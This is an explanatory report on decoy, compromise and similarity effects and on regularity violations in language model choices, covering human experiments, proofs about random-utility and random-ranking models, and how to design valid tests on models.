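# Regularity violations and decoy effects in language model choices

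## Choice sets, choice shares and the three context effects

A language model often gives different answers when asked the same question several times. Suppose a researcher asks a model which of two pairs of headphones to buy. Pair A costs $100 and has a sound-quality rating of 60 out of 100; pair B costs $150 and has a rating of 80. She asks 100 times, each time in a fresh conversation, and the model picks A 60 times and B 40 times. She then adds pair C, which costs $170 and has a rating of 75, and asks another 100 times. The model now picks A 45 times, B 52 times and C 3 times.

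The options listed in one question form the *choice set* (many authors say "menu"). An option's *choice share* is the probability that the model chooses it from a given choice set or, in an experiment, the fraction of repeated runs in which it does. *Regularity* is the condition that adding an option never raises the choice share of an option already present. In symbols, if S ⊂ S′, then P(x from S) ≥ P(x from S′) for every option x in S. Suppose that adding option C to a choice set of A and B lowers A's share from 60% to 45% and raises B's from 40% to 52%, with C chosen in the remaining 3% of runs. The fall in A's share is consistent with regularity, but the rise in B's share violates it, because B was already in the choice set and has not changed.

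Regularity, the condition that adding an option cannot increase the share of an existing one, is intuitive but not logically necessary. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) repeats an earlier example from Corbin and Marley about a diner who never orders the most expensive dish. If the restaurant adds a more expensive dish, she can now order the one that used to be the most expensive, and its share goes up. She is following her rule consistently, but the rule makes a dish's appeal depend on what else the restaurant serves.

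### How a language model produces choice shares

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token it could write next. This score is the token's *logit*. If the question asks for a single letter, the logits that matter are those of "A", "B" and so on. A formula, the *softmax*, then turns logits into probabilities:

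P(A) = exp(z_A / T) / [exp(z_A / T) + exp(z_B / T) + …]

Here z_A is the logit of "A", the sum in the brackets runs over all the candidate tokens, and T is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the output is. The program then draws one token at random with these probabilities. If the logits are 2 for "A" and 1 for "B", and we ignore all other tokens, A's share is 73% at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5, and it approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. A choice share therefore depends on both the model and the temperature. Repeated sampling only estimates the share. If the true share is 50%, the standard error over 100 runs is 5 percentage points. Many models also write out some reasoning before they answer. Each token of that reasoning is drawn at random too, so the share can't be read from a single softmax.

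The *log-odds* of two options is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their choice shares, measured in nats. For a one-token answer, it equals (z_A − z_B) / T, which is 1 nat in the example when the temperature T is 1.

This formula guarantees regularity if adding an option leaves the other logits unchanged. Suppose option C enters with a logit of −1 and the other two logits stay the same. The shares of A, B and C become 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. A and B shrink in proportion, so the ratio between them stays at about 2.7 to 1. This constancy of ratios is called *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA), and it is stronger than regularity, because options that shrink in proportion can never grow. But the network computes its logits from the whole prompt, which now includes a line about C. If that line raises A's logit from 2 to 2.5, A's share rises from 73% without C to 80% with it, which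 violates both IIA and regularity. Whether a model's choices satisfy regularity therefore has to be tested by experiment.

### Two explanations of varied answers

One explanation of the 60–40 split is that the language model has a single stable set of utilities, numbers that measure how good each option is, and that its choices vary because of noise. Each run adds a random amount to each utility, and the model chooses the option with the highest total. If A's utility is slightly higher than B's, the model chooses A in most runs and B in the rest. This explanation is a *random-utility model*. Other authors often use the term more broadly, but this report uses it only for models in which the distribution of the noise does not depend on the choice set.

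The rival explanation, the *persona mixture* hypothesis, replaces the single set of utilities with several *personas*, each a character or point of view with its own preferences. A language model learns from text by many kinds of writers and can answer from many points of view. On this hypothesis, its choices vary because it draws different personas on different runs. Perhaps 60 of the runs came from something like a thrifty student, who always takes the cheaper pair, and 40 from something like a hi-fi enthusiast, who never does. The *random-preference model* formalizes this hypothesis. In it, each run draws a complete ranking of the options, with fixed probabilities, and selects the highest-ranked option offered.

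Which of these is right matters to a researcher who reads choices as preferences. Suppose she wants to learn what a model values and collects thousands of answers about which of two outcomes is better. If there are stable utilities under the noise, averaging over runs will reveal them, and they should predict choices she never asked about. If there is a mixture, an average preference of 60% for A describes neither the student nor the enthusiast, and she would do better to find out what in a prompt elicits each one.

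Choice shares alone may not be enough for her to decide between random rankings and random utilities. Davis-Stober, Marley and colleagues note in *An Illustrated Guide to Context Effects* that the two can generate exactly the same choice shares when the list of options is finite and "random utilities" is meant in the broad sense. Shares can still count against both explanations together, because both imply regularity as long as the noise, or the mix of personas, stays the same when the list grows. In the headphone example, A beats B on a list of two but loses to it on a list of three, so "the model prefers A" is true only for the list of two.

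### Decoy, compromise and near-copy

Studies of these effects usually describe every option by two attributes that trade off, such as price and quality. On a chart with cheapness on the horizontal axis and quality on the vertical axis, A is to the right of B because it is cheaper, and B is higher because it sounds better. C is below and to the left of B because it sounds worse and costs more. B therefore *dominates* C, meaning that it is better on both attributes. A does not dominate C, because A is cheaper but sounds worse. B is called the *target*, the option that the researcher expects adding C to help, while A is the *competitor* and C is the *decoy*.

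The table adds three different newcomers, one at a time, to the same two pairs. The shares are again invented.

| Added option | Price | Rating | Share of A | Share of B | Share of added option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 60% | 40% | – |
| C, worse than B on both attributes | $170 | 75 | 45% | 52% | 3% |
| D, an extreme option | $200 | 100 | 42% | 38% | 20% |
| E, a near-copy of B | $155 | 82 | 56% | 23% | 21% |

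C produces an *attraction effect*, in which adding a decoy raises the target's choice share. The decoy is worse than the target in every respect but not worse than the competitor in every respect. This is also called the "asymmetric dominance effect".

Adding D makes B the middle option in both price and quality. If B gains as a result, this is a *compromise effect*, but the gain can be measured in two ways. B's own share in the table falls from 40% to 38%, because many choices go to D. Relative to A, though, B gains. It was chosen twice for every three times A was chosen, and now it is chosen about nine times for every ten. Many authors count this as a compromise effect, and it is consistent with regularity, which would be violated only if B's share rose above 40%.

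Adding E produces the *similarity effect*, in which a new option takes share mainly from the options it resembles. E takes 21 points, 17 of them from B. No existing option gains share, so regularity holds, but IIA fails, as it does with C and D. Davis-Stober and colleagues show that the similarity and compromise effects, under their best-known definitions, are consistent with random utility, unlike the original attraction effect.

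### The human experiments

Research on these effects began with human choices. In 1972 the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed elimination by aspects, a theory built around the similarity effect. In this theory, the chooser picks a desirable feature at random, with important features more likely to be picked, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one option remains. Near-copies share most of their features, so they tend to stay in the running together and then split the choice share that either would have received alone. The theory satisfies regularity, and as late as 1977 the psychologist Duncan Luce remarked that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had refuted.

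Huber and colleagues refuted regularity with decoys. They had 153 business students choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera films and television sets, with each option described by two numbers. One target was a six-pack of beer at $1.80 with a quality rating of 50, and its competitor cost $2.60 with a rating of 70. Averaged over the six products, a decoy raised the target's share by 9.2 points, and the share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons between groups. The size of the effect depended on the decoy's position. Decoys like a beer at $1.80 rated 40, which extends the range of quality downwards, raised the target's share by 13 points. Decoys like a beer at $2.20 rated 50, which falls between the other two on price, raised it by 4 points, which was not statistically significant.

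Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys. The target's share was 53% without the decoy and 56% with it. The effect is smaller, perhaps because students remembered and repeated their earlier answers. This test is also stricter, because its percentages count the 2% of choices that went to the decoy. The comparison between groups sets the target against the competitor and may leave out the people who chose the decoy. That alone would raise the target's share slightly, though hardly by nine points. When Huber and colleagues treated a switch to the decoy as a loss for the target, the result of the repeat test was only marginally significant (p < 0.10).

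Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, reported a later, larger experiment with 372 marketing students. A $1.90 beer took 31% of choices against a single rival and 43% when a decoy that it dominated was added. The rival took 55% of choices in the larger set, leaving 2% for the decoy. Because the 43% is a share of all choices, including those for the decoy, the increase violates regularity. With a decoy that the rival dominated, the $1.90 beer's share fell to 19%.

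Simonson also predicted the compromise effect and found it. A calculator with 16 functions and a 3% chance of needing repair took 48% of choices as the middle option of three and 26% as an extreme one. Neither set of calculators contained the other, so the comparison does not test regularity. His apartment study comes closer to a test. A flat six miles away took 50% of choices against one rival, and 66% when students also read about a third flat, one mile away and in worse condition, that was no longer available and so could not take any share itself. Simonson explains the attraction and compromise effects by proposing that people undecided between two options look for a reason to choose one, such as that it is plainly better than another option or that it is in the middle. Students who expected to defend their choices in class showed a larger attraction effect, as he had predicted, but not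 a larger compromise effect.

By 2006 the attraction effect was standard evidence against textbook models of choice, but there was little other evidence that people violate regularity. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) reviewed how far people obey five principles of consistent choice, and Davis-Stober and colleagues observe that the attraction effect is the only evidence against regularity in that review. Violations look rare without a carefully placed decoy. Davis-Stober and colleagues cite an experiment by McCausland and others (2020) that offered people every subset of a list of options and found strong evidence against random utility in 4 of 141 participants.

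### How general is the attraction effect?

Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) challenged the attraction effect in *The Limits of Attraction*. They ran 19 studies in which people could taste the options, see them, or read a non-numerical description of at least one attribute, and found no attraction effect in any. In some, the decoy seemed to reduce the share of the option it was meant to help, a *repulsion effect*. When they added a watered-down grape drink to a choice between ordinary cherry and ordinary grape, the share of ordinary grape fell from 53% to 39% (p = 0.06).

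Frederick and colleagues then held the options constant and varied only the presentation. People chose between a 73% chance of $197 and a 28% chance of $516, with or without a decoy slightly worse than the riskier gamble. When the probabilities were written as numbers, the decoy raised the risky gamble's share from 14% to 28%. When they were shown as shaded areas on a wheel, the share barely moved, from 24% to 26%. Choices between television sets showed a similar contrast. The decoy raised the target's share from 33% to 57% when picture quality was given as a number, but lowered it from 53% to 35% when quality was shown in a photograph, although the fall was only marginally significant and did not recur in a much larger repeat. Frederick and colleagues conclude that the effect has little practical importance for shoppers. It matters more for language models, because a written question with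 a price and a rating for each option is the format in which the human effect is most dependable.

Yang and Lynn's *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, a second critical paper from the same year, found the same limit, according to *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* (Devine, Goulding and colleagues, 2025). But the effect can occur without printed numbers. In *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023) showed people photographs of olive oil bottles, in which a bigger bottle meant more oil at a higher price. A decoy the same size as the big bottle, but not full, raised the big bottle's share from 42.5% to 69.9%. Brendl and colleagues had dropped the 24 people who chose a decoy, but even if all 24 had been in this group, the share would still be about 66%. With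 attributes that have no magnitude, such as colour or shape, decoys had the opposite effect. Brendl and colleagues infer that it helps if people can perceive an attribute as more or less of something. That fits the bottles and the grape drink better than it fits the wheel, where the shaded area is surely a magnitude but the decoy had no effect. Brendl and colleagues themselves call magnitudes neither necessary nor sufficient.

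The decoy's position also matters, as the beer example suggested. In *A Map of Decoy Influence in Human Multialternative Choice* (2020), Dumbalska and colleagues placed decoys across the plane of price and quality rather than at a few selected points. Devine and colleagues cite it among the laboratory studies in which the strength of the effect depends on how far the decoy is from the option that dominates it.

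In their own study, Devine and colleagues looked for decoy effects in 3.6 million wine purchases made in British supermarkets in 2019. Sales records do not list what was on the shelf, so they inferred each choice set from the wines that customers of one store bought on one day. They took quality from the ratings on a wine website. They then picked 20 pairs of popular wines that sold about equally well, with one wine cheaper and the other rated higher. When one wine of a pair beat the average of the other wines in the shop on both price and quality, its share of the pair's purchases rose by roughly one percentage point. Infrequent wine buyers showed this shift clearly, while frequent buyers showed little or no shift. Because the analysis measured only how purchases were split between the two wines in a pair, the result is evidence against IIA but does not test regularity.

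## Why random-utility and random-preference models both imply regularity

Regularity requires that P(x from S) ≥ P(x from S′) for every option x in a choice set S, where S′ is a larger set that contains S. A researcher can test this only by offering both sets. An experiment that offers only pairs can't test regularity, because no pair contains another pair.

Caliari and Petri (2025), in *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload*, remark that regularity appears throughout the theory of random choice but lacks a convincing interpretation of its own. Authors usually explain it by analogy with *property α*, a rule for choice without randomness. Under this rule, anyone who would choose x from a list should also choose x from any shorter version of that list that still includes it. For example, if a restaurant is the best in town, it is also the best on its street. Both proofs rely on this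 rule, applying it to one run at a time.

### The proof for random rankings

Braga's *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?* uses the random-preference model from a 1995 paper by the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden. In this model, each run draws a ranking at random. Braga finds that some sets of probabilities for the rankings can reproduce even preference reversals, in which people choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they turned down. However, no set of probabilities can reproduce a violation of regularity.

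Suppose a run draws a ranking in which x comes first among the options in S′. Every option in S is also in S′, so x also comes first among the options in S. The rankings that select x from S therefore include all those that select x from S′. They may also include others, in which x comes first in S but ranks below an option found only in S′. The total probability of the rankings that select x from S is at least as large, so x is at least as likely to be chosen from S as from S′, as regularity requires.

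In the headphones example, pairs A, B and C have six possible rankings. When the list is A and B, the model picks A under the rankings ABC, ACB and CAB. When C joins the list, it picks A only under ABC and ACB. A's loss is therefore exactly the probability of CAB, and B's loss is likewise the probability of CBA. In the invented data, A fell from 60% to 45%, so CAB would need a probability of 15%. B rose from 40% to 52%, so CBA would need a probability of −12%, which is impossible. The two numbers add up to C's share of 3% because CAB and CBA are the rankings that put C first. No fixed mix of personas with settled rankings could therefore have produced these shares, regardless of how many personas there are or what they prefer.

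If the researcher also offers the other two pairs, the same subtraction gives her the probabilities of all six rankings. If none is negative, that mix of rankings reproduces her data exactly. So with three options and a full set of shares, regularity is the only thing the random-preference model requires. With four or more options, the model must also satisfy stronger conditions.

### The proof for utilities with noise

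The idea of adding noise to stable utilities goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who proposed in 1927 that people compare fluctuating impressions of things. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) studies a version in which every option's noise is independent and has the same distribution. The proof of regularity doesn't require the noise to be independent or to have the same distribution for every option.

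A single draw of the noise gives one number for every option that could appear. If the utilities of A, B and C are 2, 1.8 and 0.5, and the noise is −0.3, +0.4 and +0.1, the totals are 1.7, 2.2 and 0.6, so B wins from the list of three. B also wins from the list of A and B, since removing C doesn't change the other totals. Another draw might add 2 to C, for a total of 2.5. If that is the highest total, C wins from the list of three, and A or B wins from the shorter list. For any draw, an option in S that has the highest total in S′ also has the highest total in S, so the draws that make x win from S include all the draws that make it win from S′.

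The researcher asks about S in some conversations and about S′ in others, and the noise is different every time. The proof requires only that the noise have the same distribution for both lists. The noise can be large or small, skewed, or correlated between options. But if a third option made the model more erratic, the two choice shares would come from different noise distributions, and the proof would no longer apply.

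Regularity also holds when options tie, provided the model breaks ties evenly. If x ties with one other option for best in S, the model chooses x half the time. A new option can join the tie, beat x outright or make no difference, and none of these raises x's share.

### Personas with noise of their own

A defender of personas might object that real personas would be less consistent. The thrifty student might sometimes take the expensive headphones, and the enthusiast might sometimes choose out of character too. Perhaps mixing different personas and adding noise within each one could violate regularity, even though neither can do so alone.

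It can't, if the mixture has fixed weights. Suppose that persona k answers a fraction w(k) of the runs and that its own choice shares are P_k. The overall share is a weighted average:

P(x from S) = w(1) P_1(x from S) + w(2) P_2(x from S) + …

Each persona is a random-utility model, so each term on the right stays the same or falls when the list grows. Their weighted average therefore can't rise.

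Suppose the student answers 60% of the runs and chooses A over B 90% of the time, while the enthusiast answers the other 40% and chooses A 15% of the time. A's overall share is then 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 15% = 60%, as in the original example. If adding C lowers B's share by 1 point in the student's answers and 2 points in the enthusiast's, B's overall share falls from 40% to 38.6%. For B to rise to 52%, at least one persona would have to choose B more often than before, which its noisy utilities rule out, or the enthusiast would have to answer more of the runs, which would mean the weights had changed.

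There can be any number of personas, with different amounts of noise. The same algebra applies to a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Each chain of reasoning gives its own probabilities for the final answer, and the overall choice share is the average of these over all the chains the model might write. If the chains and their probabilities were the same for both lists, and each chain's answers obeyed regularity, the average would too. But real reasoning usually discusses the options on the list, so the first condition is unlikely to hold.

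### Why choice shares can't separate the two families

As Davis-Stober and colleagues note, random rankings and random utilities can generate the same choice shares, so any pattern of shares inconsistent with one explanation is also inconsistent with the other. This equivalence holds when there are finitely many options and the noise may have any joint distribution. The classic source is Block and Marschak's *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response* (1959), a discussion paper that appeared in a book the following year.

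Yellott explains this kind of equivalence between theories of choice using a complete experiment, which measures the shares for every list of two or more options. Three options give four such lists, four give 11, and ten give 1,013. Each theory allows some of the possible results and forbids the rest. If two theories allow the same results, no result could lead anyone to reject one in favour of the other.

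A random-utility model can be converted into a random-preference model with identical shares. Each draw of the noise ranks the options from highest total utility to lowest. The probability of each ranking, such as BAC, is the sum of the probabilities of all the draws that produce it.

The other direction is more surprising. Suppose three equally common personas have the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the overall pairwise choices go in a circle, each by 67% to 33%. From the full list, each option is chosen a third of the time. A random-utility model with stable utilities can produce these choices. Suppose each option gets 3 points when it comes first in the ranking, 2 when it comes second and 1 when it comes last. Every option averages 2 points, which is its stable utility, and the difference from that average on each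 run (+1, 0 or −1) is its noise. All three options are then equally good and the noise has the same distribution on every list, but the choices still go in a circle because the noise is correlated across options. Whenever A gets +1, B gets 0 and C gets −1.

It seems fair to object that the "noise" contains everything that made the personas different. Despite the equivalence, a researcher can separate the two explanations by restricting one of them, most obviously by requiring the noise to be independent across options. Suppose she lists a cheap, a mid-priced and an expensive pair of headphones, and the model is an equal mixture of two personas without noise: a student who ranks them from cheapest to most expensive and an enthusiast who ranks them in reverse. The model chooses the mid-priced pair 50% of the time against either rival alone, and never when all three are listed.

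Independent noise can't produce those shares. If the middling pair's total on some run is t, its chance of winning from the list of three is the chance that the cheap pair's total is below t times the chance that the expensive pair's total is below t. Both chances increase with t, so the average of their product is at least the product of their averages, and the middling pair's share from three must be at least 50% × 50% = 25%. A share of zero would therefore count against independent noise but would be consistent with the two personas. It would also be consistent with correlated noise. For instance, a random weight on sound quality in each run would push the totals of the cheap and expensive pairs in opposite directions.

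Restricting the personas also makes the persona explanation testable. Two personas without noise can put at most two different options first, so a model that sometimes picks each of three options from the same list must have more than two personas, or some noise. The equivalence covers only how often the model chooses each option from each list, so a researcher can also test for personas by comparing answers across questions. If a persona lasts for a whole conversation, answers to several questions in that conversation should be correlated in a way that fresh noise for each question would not produce.

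Finding that a language model obeys regularity would not confirm either explanation. *Normative Ceilings and Stochastic Giving* (Hashidate and Yoshihara, 2026) points to another family of theories, *additive perturbed utility*, in which the chooser deliberately decides how much to randomize by weighing the expected utility of her choice probabilities against a cost that depends on those probabilities. If this cost is the same for every choice set and every option, her choices satisfy regularity but do not always fit a random-utility model. A regularity violation is more informative because it rules out random utility, random preference, and this form of additive perturbed utility together.

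### Regularity and independence of irrelevant alternatives

The most famous condition on choice shares is stronger than regularity, and confusing the two makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Luce proposed it in 1959. *Luce's choice axiom*, in the form given by *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*, is

P(x from S′) = P(x from S) × P(S from S′),

where P(S from S′) is the total share of all the options in S when the model chooses from S′. Suppose C joins A and B and takes 3%. A and B then have 97% between them, and the axiom requires them to divide it 60–40 as before, which gives 58.2% and 38.8%. The ratio of their shares stays the same, so IIA holds, and regularity with it.

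The softmax formula satisfies Luce's axiom if the logits don't change with the list. It is also a random-utility model, because Holman and Marley showed in the 1960s that adding independent noise with the *double exponential* (Gumbel) distribution to stable utilities gives exactly Luce's choice shares. The probability that this noise is below t is exp(−e^(−t)). For a language model, the stable utility is the logit and the temperature sets the size of the noise. Yellott proved that among models with independent, identically distributed noise, only this type of distribution gives Luce's choice shares when an experiment includes lists of three as well as pairs. With pairs alone, other distributions also match Luce's axiom exactly, and Thurstone's normal distribution gives almost the same predictions.

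Yellott also gives an example in which someone can choose coffee, tea or milk, and then the waiter replaces each drink with ten identical cups of it. It seems reasonable that her chance of having coffee shouldn't change. If the noise is independent and identically distributed, the double exponential is the only distribution that guarantees this. With normal noise, ten cups of each drink would make her more likely to choose her favourite, because the best of ten normal draws varies less than a single draw, so differences in utility matter more.

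Luce's axiom gives implausible results when only one of the options is duplicated. The economist Gérard Debreu pointed this out in 1960 with an example that *Debreu's choice model* retells as a choice between a car and a blue bus. Suppose each gets 50%, and the city adds a red bus that differs from the blue one only in its paint. Luce's axiom requires the car and the blue bus to keep equal shares, so if the two buses are also equally popular, all three get 33%. But the red bus gives drivers no new reason to switch, so the plausible shares are 50% for the car and 25% for each bus. The ratio of car to blue bus then rises from 1 to 2, which violates IIA, but regularity holds because no option has gained share.

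A persona mixture produces this similarity effect. If half the runs draw a persona who always drives and half draw one who takes whichever bus comes first, IIA fails in the combined shares even though neither persona's preferences change. Noise can also produce the effect if the two buses share most of it, so that on a run when one bus looks attractive, the other does too. An IIA failure therefore rules out Luce's model, or a softmax with fixed logits, but is compatible with most random-utility and random-preference models.

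An attraction effect may or may not violate regularity. Suppose the target and competitor each have a 50% share before a decoy is added. If the shares become 49% for the target, 41% for the competitor and 10% for the decoy, the target's share has risen relative to the competitor's, so IIA fails. But both have lost share, so regularity holds. A mix of rankings can produce this result if the decoy ranks first in 10% of the runs and most of those runs would otherwise have gone to the competitor. If the shares instead become 60%, 38% and 2%, the target has gained 10 points, so regularity fails as well. Someone who compares only the target with the competitor would count both results as attraction effects.

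To illustrate the compromise effect, suppose two options are each chosen 50% of the time, and adding an extreme option makes one of them the middle option. If the middle option's share falls to 45% and the other original option's share falls to 30%, IIA fails but regularity holds. If both shares fell to 45%, IIA would hold too. If the middle option's share rises to 55%, regularity fails.

Hashidate and Yoshihara calculate an example in which adding an option makes a middle option more likely to be chosen. Someone divides $10 with a stranger and can either keep everything or split it equally. In their model, she keeps everything with probability 71.5% and splits equally with probability 28.5%. When she can also give everything away, she does so with probability 19.5%, while the probability of keeping everything falls to 48.3% and that of splitting equally rises to 32.2%. In their theory, the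 most generous option available sets a standard that the chooser feels pressure to meet. A higher standard makes her choices less sensitive to money, so the amount of noise in them effectively depends on which options are available.

They built the theory partly to explain an experiment by Filiz-Ozbay, Ozbay and Vu (2025), in which 104 people saw nested lists of this kind and assigned weights to different ways of dividing $10. Of these people, 42% violated regularity, whereas McCausland and others found strong evidence against random utility for only 4 of 141 participants. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is based on weights that people set themselves and the second on a statistical judgement about repeated choices.

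Some economists also use "independence of irrelevant alternatives" (IIA) for property α, the rule about choice without randomness. Caliari and Petri quote several authors who treat regularity as the random counterpart of that rule. A reported "IIA violation" may therefore be close to a regularity violation in this sense, while in Luce's sense it may be only a change in the ratio of two options' choice probabilities when another option is added, as in the red bus example.

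Even the link between property α and regularity is looser than those authors suggest. Caliari and Petri consider a chooser who first makes a shortlist and then picks from it at random, with probabilities proportional to fixed weights. Suppose x has a weight of 1 and y has a weight of 9, and both make the shortlist when they are the only options. Then x is chosen 10% of the time. Adding z, which also has a weight of 1 and knocks y off the shortlist, raises x's share to 50%, which violates regularity. The shortlist can still obey property α, because any option shortlisted from the larger set is also shortlisted from every smaller set that contains it. Caliari and Petri prove that choices of this kind are regular for every possible set of weights only if the shortlist always consists of the options that tie for best on one fixed scale. The proof for random rankings avoids this problem because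 each ranking selects a single option, so there is no shortlist from which one option can drop out and raise another's share.

### How far the log-odds can move

Studies often report how an added option changes the relative shares of the target and competitor without giving the shares of all three options. This change tests IIA directly, and it also tests regularity if the researcher knows how often the model chose the added option.

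Suppose the target had share p and the competitor had 1 − p, and the added option takes share c. Let a be the part of c that comes from the target and b the part that comes from the competitor, so that a + b = c. The target now has p − a and the competitor has 1 − p − b. The log-odds of target to competitor were ln(p / (1 − p)) and are now ln((p − a) / (1 − p − b)). Subtracting gives the change:

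change = ln(1 − a/p) − ln(1 − b/(1 − p)).

Regularity requires that neither a nor b is negative. The target does best when a = 0 and b = c, so that the newcomer takes everything from the competitor. It does worst when a = c and b = 0. The change in the log-odds must therefore lie between

ln(1 − c/p) and −ln(1 − c/(1 − p)),

as long as c is smaller than both original shares. With two original options and one newcomer, a change inside this range also guarantees regularity, because the log-odds fall steadily as a rises from 0 to c. IIA allows no change at all.

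The table applies the range to the cases above and to Simonson's beer experiment, with changes in nats. In the bus example, the car serves as the target.

| Case | Before: target / competitor | After: target / competitor / added | Change in log-odds | Range allowed by regularity | Regularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity (car, bus) | 50 / 50 | 50 / 25 / 25 | +0.69 | −0.69 to +0.69 | Holds, at the limit |
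| Attraction, weaker | 50 / 50 | 49 / 41 / 10 | +0.18 | −0.22 to +0.22 | Holds |
| Attraction, stronger | 50 / 50 | 60 / 38 / 2 | +0.46 | −0.04 to +0.04 | Fails |
| Compromise, weaker | 50 / 50 | 45 / 30 / 25 | +0.41 | −0.69 to +0.69 | Holds |
| Compromise, stronger | 50 / 50 | 55 / 25 / 20 | +0.79 | −0.51 to +0.51 | Fails |
| Headphones with decoy C | 40 / 60 | 52 / 45 / 3 | +0.55 | −0.08 to +0.05 | Fails |
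| Simonson's beers | 31 / 69 | 43 / 55 / 2 | +0.55 | −0.07 to +0.03 | Fails |

The car gains 0.69 nats on the blue bus without violating regularity, while the stronger attraction effect violates it with a gain of only 0.46 nats. The outcomes differ because of how many choices the added option took. The red bus took a quarter of all choices, and all of them could have come from the blue bus. The decoy took only 2%, which is too little to explain the attraction effect in the same way.

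When the model almost never chooses the added option, regularity allows almost no change in the log-odds between the two original options. With p = 0.5 and c = 0.001, the log-odds can move by about 0.002 nats in either direction, which changes the target's share of the choices between those two options by 0.05 percentage points. Even ten thousand runs would be far too few to detect a change that small, so any failure of IIA that a researcher could detect by repeated sampling would also violate regularity. A repulsion effect violates regularity just as an attraction effect does, because if an option that the model never picks lowers the target's share, the competitor must gain what the target loses.

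When the original shares are unequal, regularity allows the log-odds to move further in one direction than the other. If the target starts at 95% and the added option takes 2%, the log-odds can rise by 0.51 nats but fall by only 0.02. The largest rise occurs when the added option takes its entire share from the competitor, which drops from 5% to 3% while the target stays at 95%. A shift of half a nat would violate regularity if the two options had started level, but here regularity can allow it. A researcher who works with log-odds therefore needs the original shares as well as the share of the added option.

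## What a valid test of regularity on a language model requires

To test regularity, a researcher needs two prompts that differ only in the added option. In the headphones example, one prompt lists A and B, and the other lists A, B and C. An instruction like "You have two options, reply with A or B" would have to change with the list, so she writes "Choose one of the options below" in both. She keeps the letters and descriptions of A and B the same, and decides in advance that B is the target.

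Each question starts a fresh conversation, so that no answer can influence the next. She also sends the two prompts in random order, because otherwise she might mistake a model update partway through for an effect of C. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, guarded against such drift when they tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for every listed option. They shuffled the calls, requested the same version of Jev each time, and set the run to stop if any other version responded. At the end they repeated the lists of two and found that the log-odds had moved by only 0.001 nats on average.

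The researcher then compares B's share on the two lists with a one-sided test, because regularity forbids only a rise. A repulsion effect would raise A's share instead. To check for that as well, she needs a second one-sided test, with each run at the 2.5% level to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%.

### How many answers the test needs

If the target's share is p on the shorter list and q on the longer one, the number of answers needed from each list is approximately

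n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)².

The value 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.842 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a rise of the assumed size. For a rise from 0.50 to 0.56, the formula gives 6.18 × 0.4964 / 0.0036, or about 850 answers per choice set. Detecting a rise from 0.50 to 0.60 takes about 300 answers per set, and detecting a rise to 0.53 takes about 3,400. With the 100 runs per list in the headphones example, the researcher would have only slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 52%.

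The formula assumes independent answers to a single prompt. Running that prompt 850 times shows how the model chooses between these headphones, but not how it chooses between beers. To make a claim about consumer products in general, she needs to test many products, and the number of products matters more than the number of runs for each.

### Which answers to count

The target's share is the number of answers that choose it divided by the number of all answers, including those that choose the decoy. Many studies of people instead use the *relative choice share of the target*, which *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making* (Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp, 2022) defines as the number of choices of the target divided by the number of choices of either the target or the competitor.

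Leaving out the decoy's choices turns the test into one of IIA. Suppose B gets 50% of all answers with or without C on the list, and C takes its choices entirely from A. If C takes 2%, B's share of the choices between A and B rises from 50% to 51%. If C takes 27%, it rises to 68%. B's share of all answers is still 50% in both cases, so the result violates IIA but not regularity. In *Gaze-dependent evidence accumulation predicts multi-alternative risky choice behaviour*, people chose the decoy in 2% of attraction trials and 27% of compromise trials. The relative share is therefore a tolerable substitute for the share of all answers when the model hardly ever picks the decoy, but a poor one in a compromise experiment.

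Refusals and unreadable answers belong in the denominator too. The model can fail to choose from either list, so the researcher can treat "no valid choice" as an outcome common to both. Suppose the model picks A in 40% of runs, picks B in 40%, and refuses in 20%. When C is added, the model picks A in 25% of runs, B in 40% and C in 5%, and refuses in 30%. B's share of all runs is still 40%, but its share of valid answers has risen from 50% to 57%.

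Including refusals in the total can also mislead. If adding C makes the model refuse less often, B's share of all runs can rise while its share of valid answers stays the same. The researcher should therefore report both shares and the refusal rate for each list. If refusals are rare, she can also apply a stricter test by counting every refusal on the shorter list as a choice of B and every refusal on the longer list as a choice of another option. If B's share still rises, refusals can't explain the increase.

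For most models, the stricter test would lose little power to detect violations. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that ten of twelve models put over 95% of their probability on the letters offered. But Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on other tokens, which would leave the test almost no chance of finding a violation. Refusals can also depend on the order of the options. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), responses to 7.8% of the questions in a social bias test switched between an answer and an abstention when only the order of the options changed.

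### Temperature zero

At a temperature of zero, the model always writes the token with the highest logit, so every choice share for a given prompt is 0 or 1. If the model picks A from a list of A and B, but picks B when C is added, B's share for that prompt rises from 0 to 1. This is the largest possible violation of regularity, and a single fixed ranking of the options can't produce it.

It is worth repeating each prompt a few times even at temperature zero, where one answer from each list is in principle enough. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) reports occasional variation at that setting in all three models tested.

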